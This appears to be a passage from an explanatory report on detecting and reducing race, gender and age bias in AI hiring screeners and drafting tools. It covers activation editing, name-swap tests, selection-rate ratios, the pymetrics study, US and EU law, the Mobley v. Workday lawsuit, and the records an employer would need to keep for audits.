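Much of the signal remained after the most revealing words were removed and the models retrained, which lowered accuracy by up to 5.5% and the balanced measure by up to 2.7%. Removing more words would damage the letters, because the words whose removal most often changed one model's guess included "research", "leadership" and "anesthesia", which a training programme needs to read. Leininger and colleagues' German résumés also show that some gender cues are harmless grammar. A rule that deletes every predictive word would therefore remove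 useful information without necessarily making the decision fairer.

### Editing a model's internal representations

Another approach changes how the model processes the document without changing the document itself. Karvonen and Marks did this with directions for race and gender, using the same idea of a direction that Fuentes and Mueller applied to competence. The method for race has four steps.

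1. Give the model many short texts about people with Black-coded or white-coded names, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its typical spread, so that numbers that always vary a lot don't dominate, and scale the whole list to a length of one. This gives the direction for race.
3. Find where each group's average lies along the direction, and take the midpoint.
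4. When the model reads a real résumé, move the activations for every token to that midpoint, at every layer, and leave everything else about them unchanged.

If **v** is the list of activations for a token, **u** the direction and *b* the midpoint, then the last step is

new **v** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

where **v** · **u** is the token's position along the direction. Suppose that the white-coded average lies at 5 and the Black-coded average at 1, so that the midpoint is 3. A token at 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and a token at 1.2 moves up by 1.8. Both end at 3, and the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. The researchers did the same for gender.

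They chose the midpoint because the simpler edit of setting the position to zero left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero can be far from any value that normally occurs in a model, while the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

The edit worked in all four open-weight models. With Meta's company description in the prompt, Mistral's 24B model had favoured Black candidates by 11 points, and the edit brought the gap close to zero. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The directions came from short synthetic texts but also worked on real résumés. On résumés without names, the edit also reduced the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, which deleting names would not have done.

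The edit slightly lowered two models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and lowered the other two models' scores more, as the table shows.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −3.7 |

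In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points.

This is the most effective remedy that researchers have tested on screening, but few users can apply it because it requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models through a website or programming interface don't normally provide. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates, and only men and women. They didn't test drafting, where the edit might cause mistakes because a model needs to know a person's gender to choose the right pronouns. They also cite an earlier attempt, with a different method and two small models, that removed about half of the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

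### Checking a single draft

Someone writing a single letter can avoid most of these problems by withholding the person's name from the model, so that the name can't influence the draft. The manager who wants a reference for Lakisha Washington can first list the facts: two years as a shift supervisor, an associate degree and good attendance. She then asks for a letter about "the employee", leaving out the name, pronouns and irrelevant hobbies, and adds the name and pronouns to the draft herself.

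If she already has a draft, she can remove the name and pronouns from her request, send it again in a new session and compare the two letters. She should first check which facts each letter includes and whether either claims anything that isn't in her notes. Then she can look at what each letter praises. For example, one may praise the person for running the shift and the other for being pleasant to work with.

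One pair of drafts can't show whether the name caused a difference. Even with the temperature at zero, identical résumés in the Japanese study received the same score only 83% of the time, and letters vary much more than scores. Three or four drafts of each kind would give a better idea of what the model tends to leave out. But she doesn't need to know the cause to improve the letter. If the nameless drafts say that the employee supervised a shift and the named one doesn't, she can add that, and if any draft invents an award, she can delete it.

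## What would show bias in a system already in use?

The most convincing evidence would be selection rates for each job, linked to how well those selected later performed. Few people outside the companies concerned have such data. Most evidence on language models comes from researchers who tested a model directly with their own prompt, as Gao and colleagues did. A working product has a different prompt, a cut-off and usually a recruiter who can overrule it, and each of these can create or remove a gap between groups.

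Evidence from real use can be ranked by how much it shows about what happens to real people. A vendor's own audit is the weakest, followed in increasing strength by name-swap tests on the live product, logs of drafts and edits, selection rates by job, and outcomes linked to later performance. A name-swap test is still the best way to show that a name caused a difference.

### Vendor audits

A company that sells a screening tool often has the most data about it but little reason to publish bad results. Workday, whose software many large US employers use to handle job applications, says in a published fact sheet that it tests its AI for bias. Applicants who are suing the company asked for the test data, but a federal magistrate judge denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers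 had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected both. The judge also held that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning the tests in public.

The public therefore knows that Workday tests its tools but doesn't know the results. However, PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits, so the applicants' experts may be able to repeat some of the analysis. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under a lawyer's direction to keep them privileged. Outsiders will see fewer results if companies follow that advice.

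A vendor can also publish an accurate audit that misses the problem. The company pymetrics scored job applicants on how they played online games. Its researchers pooled results from all the employers it served and reported no differences between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. When independent researchers separated the results by job, they found many such differences.

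### Tests of live products

An outsider can sometimes test a product by signing up as a customer. The campaign group Privacy International did this on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026. It created ten identical job listings for a technologist and ten candidates with the same CV. It had one candidate apply to each listing, then had all ten apply to the first. The group repeated the exercise with a job for a legal officer.

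Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the scores differed enough to change whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. Talenteria says it uses OpenAI's technology for several tasks, including initial screening, but Privacy International could not establish whether this technology produced the scores.

Both platforms also gave higher scores to a CV written by ChatGPT than to one written by a person, even though ChatGPT's version named no employers or universities. This resembles the preference for model-written text that researchers have found in laboratory tests. But ChatGPT had based its CV on the language of the job description, so the platforms may have rewarded matching phrases. Scoring a human-written CV that used the same phrases would help separate the two explanations.

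The published findings don't include a comparison of names or other demographic cues, so they can't show whether either platform favours a group. They are useful because they reveal how much a live product's scores can vary by chance. Suppose that scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 8 points and that a name changes the average by 2. For a test at the 5% level that should detect the difference four times out of five,

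submissions per name = 15.7 × (8 / 2)² ≈ 250

Hardy's test of Khanmigo, which compared education plans for pupils of different races, also used a live product. Such tests cover the prompt and software that customers use, but only with the test account's settings. A real employer may choose other settings, and a test account can't show what the employer's recruiters do with the scores.

### Logs of drafts and edits

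A log of real use can show what users asked for, what the model wrote and what users changed before sending it. Suppose a hospital keeps each note that an AI scribe drafts, along with the version the doctor signs. If doctors add a missing symptom to 9% of the notes about women and 6% of the notes about men, the scribe is probably leaving out more of what women say.

Edits show only the errors that someone noticed. If doctors read notes about one group less carefully, they will correct fewer mistakes and that group's drafts will look better than they are. The hospital can check for this by comparing a random sample of notes, including notes that nobody edited, with the recordings. No published study seems to have compared edits to model-written records by the subject's gender or race.

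OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) is the best-known study of real chatbot use. The researchers took requests people had made to ChatGPT, generated answers under different user names, and had a language model look for differences. They found no difference in overall quality by the gender or race the name suggested. Names did cause some differences, but fewer than 1% of these reflected a harmful stereotype.

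That study varied the name of the person using ChatGPT. If Emily asked for a reference letter for Lakisha, it would test the effect of Emily's name but not Lakisha's. The models are also old by now, and there seems to be no published follow-up study of the people described in real documents.

### Selection rates by job

To find out whether a screener advances groups at different rates, an employer can compare those rates directly:

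selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The employer should apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. The table gives an invented example in which one tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Ratio, Black to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
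| Both jobs | 180 of 300 (60%) | 140 of 300 (47%) | 1.29 |

Job 1 falls well short of four-fifths, but the shortfall disappears when the employer combines the two jobs. The combined White selection rate is only 0.78 of the Black one, which looks like the opposite problem. Neither job favours Black applicants, but two-thirds of them applied for Job 2, which advances most people, while two-thirds of the White applicants applied for Job 1, which advances few.

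A low ratio can also arise by chance when few people apply. A common check is to divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (rate₁ − rate₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants and p is the share of all applicants who advance. For Job 1, p is 80 / 300, or 0.27, and z is 0.10 / 0.054, or about 1.85. This is just below the usual threshold of 1.96, so 300 applicants aren't quite enough to rule out chance. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 2.6. The misleading difference in the combined figures has a z of 3.3, so a significance test would not have warned the employer about it.

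Pooling results across occupations can hide gaps between men and women in the same way. In the *PNAS* study, penalties in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations cancelled out.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of a hiring algorithm in real use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), found adverse impact that was visible only when each job was analyzed separately. It used pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

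The tool, which was not a language model, scored applicants on 12 or 16 online games rather than on their résumés. The games were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. The program gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers were very likely to reject the rest, since a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

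Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the selection-rate ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They corrected for the large number of tests and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The table compares the pooled results with those by position.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
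|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

All the pooled ratios are comfortably above four-fifths. Yet about 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these were popular positions that received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants the figure was 14.7%. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. (Stanford HAI's summary describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.)

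Grouping the positions by type of occupation revealed little more than pooling them all. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, so an audit by occupation would still have missed most of the affected positions.

These results have two main limitations. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, which Bommasani and colleagues think makes their totals too low, partly because it left some positions with too few people to test. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say whether the games predicted success at work or whether a fairer test would have served the employers equally well.

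The study also examined whether relying on a single vendor led to the same people being rejected everywhere. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The tool rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were independent, only about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected all four times (0.418⁴). Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Some repeated rejections followed from the system's design, because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one company.

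Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large employers, where different companies' rejections were close to independent. The contrast is weaker than it seems because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in appeal, so several fair assessors would tend to reject the same weak candidate.

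Applying more widely would have helped. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant would need to apply for about 25 suitable positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Employers that screen with the same language model might create a similar problem, although their prompts would differ.

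### Later performance

Selection rates can't show whether a screener turned away people who would have done the job well. To find out, an employer has to compare scores with later job performance, and the most informative comparison is among people who only just passed. Suppose that 75% of the women hired with scores just above the cut-off do well in their first year, compared with 60% of the men. Women then probably had to be stronger candidates than men to pass.

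This comparison depends on a fair measure of performance. Managers' appraisals may contain the same bias as the screener, especially if a language model drafts them. Sales, error rates or time in the job may be better measures, though each can also reflect unequal treatment at work.

The employer also never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. It could learn more by interviewing a small random sample of the people the screener rejects. If many of them are good candidates, and most of those come from one group, the employer has found a bias in the screener and can also consider hiring the good candidates it rejected.

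Outcomes don't make name swaps unnecessary, since hospital admissions alone would not have revealed DeepSeek's bias against women in Young and Matthews' triage test.

No published study seems to have linked a language model's hiring scores to later job performance by gender or race.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, covers adverse impact as well as disparate treatment. A low selection-rate ratio can prompt an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but it doesn't by itself make an employer liable. Even if the employer shows that the job requires a test, the claimant can argue that another test would meet the same need with less adverse impact.

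Federal policy has moved away from enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the applicant suing Workday but later deleted the guidance on AI and adverse impact that it had cited in the case. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring their own claims.

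A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that an employer uses to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with poor results can stay in use if the employer publishes them.

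According to Mills, the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, and the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. They also say that the city's worked example for auditors seems to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Under that method, pymetrics's ratios of 0.90 and above would have looked acceptable.

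The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The category also includes tools that evaluate employees' performance, dispatch emergency services or triage patients, but the list doesn't mention writing reference letters. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and build in automatic logging. Organisations that use the systems must arrange human oversight and keep the logs for at least six months.

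The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties, and Bommasani and colleagues gave that date in May 2026. However, the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2027. Employers should check which date applies.

### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched US case on AI hiring, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its software and was rejected for all of them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he received some rejections within an hour of applying and outside business hours. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his adverse impact claims to proceed. The case has now reached the question of which applicants were scored,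 and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. The court's orders describe the three features as AI but don't establish whether any uses a large language model.

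In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday, a decision she can revisit. Workday had argued that it makes no employment recommendations, so nobody could have been denied one. She rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), writing that even if the software can't reject anyone by itself, it can still take part in the decision by scoring or ranking applicants.

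Working out who belongs in the group has been much harder. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out three stages. Applicants first listed the employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An administrator then checked whether any of those employers had used the AI features. If any had, the applicant could join, and the two sides would then ask the employers what result the software had given each person. At this final stage, the plaintiffs must prove that the AI features did not recommend them.

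An applicant can therefore join the lawsuit without proof that the software scored the application. The employer may have switched the feature off for that job or used it only in another year, and the applicant has no way of knowing. Workday's contract leaves the records with its customers. In May 2026, the magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data and could not be made to produce it. Maatman and colleagues report that some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The plaintiffs' lawyers have also caused delays, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) called "troubling" in January.

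The claims have survived several other challenges. In 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants (HR Dive), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In June she allowed claims under California law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this could make Workday liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not.

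On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. They cite 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and 27 million job offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, which Workday denies.

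According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday responded on 10 November by asking Judge Lin to refuse the larger classes and break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on whether the tools caused any difference. The plaintiffs' evidence may answer some of these arguments.

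Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the figures for 2024 imply only about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing at either kind of employer. A fairer test would compare the selection-rate ratio for older applicants between the two groups of employers. A lower ratio where the features were on would support the plaintiffs, especially if it fell when an employer switched them on.

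Judge Lin plans to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### Records to keep

Many of the disputes about Workday would be easier to settle if someone had kept a record of what the software did with each application. The table lists the records an organisation would need in order to check its own system.

| Record | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| The full input, including the hidden prompt and any description of the employer | Would the result change with another name? |
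| The model, version, settings and cut-off, with the dates on which each feature was on | Did the software process this person's case, and how? |
| The original score, label or draft | Did the output differ between groups? |
| The final decision or document, with the time and the person responsible | Did anyone correct the output, or simply accept it? |
| Gender, race, age and disability, where people agree to give them | Do selection rates or edits differ between groups? |
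| What happened later | Were the scores equally accurate for each group? |

An employer should keep these records by job and include everyone who applied, because it can't calculate a selection rate from the files of the people it hired alone. It also needs a contract with the vendor that lets it export the scores, because the vendor may hold them in a form the employer can't use. It should store demographic details separately from the application, so that recruiters and the model can't see them but an auditor can link the two later.

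To check for bias, a hospital needs the recording or transcript of a consultation as well as the drafted and signed notes, at least for a random sample of patients. Without the recording or transcript, nobody can tell whether a symptom is missing from the notes because the patient never mentioned it or because the scribe left it out. Recordings are sensitive, so the hospital would have to limit who can hear them and delete them once an auditor has compared them with the notes.

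A social care agency or police force needs the case file or call as it stood when the model summarised it. If staff later update the file, an auditor might blame the model for leaving out a fact that nobody had yet recorded. The agency should also record what service or response each person received, because a bleak summary may help someone who needs care but harm someone under suspicion.

How long to keep the records depends on how long a problem might take to be discovered. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the age claim against Workday covers applications going back to September 2020.
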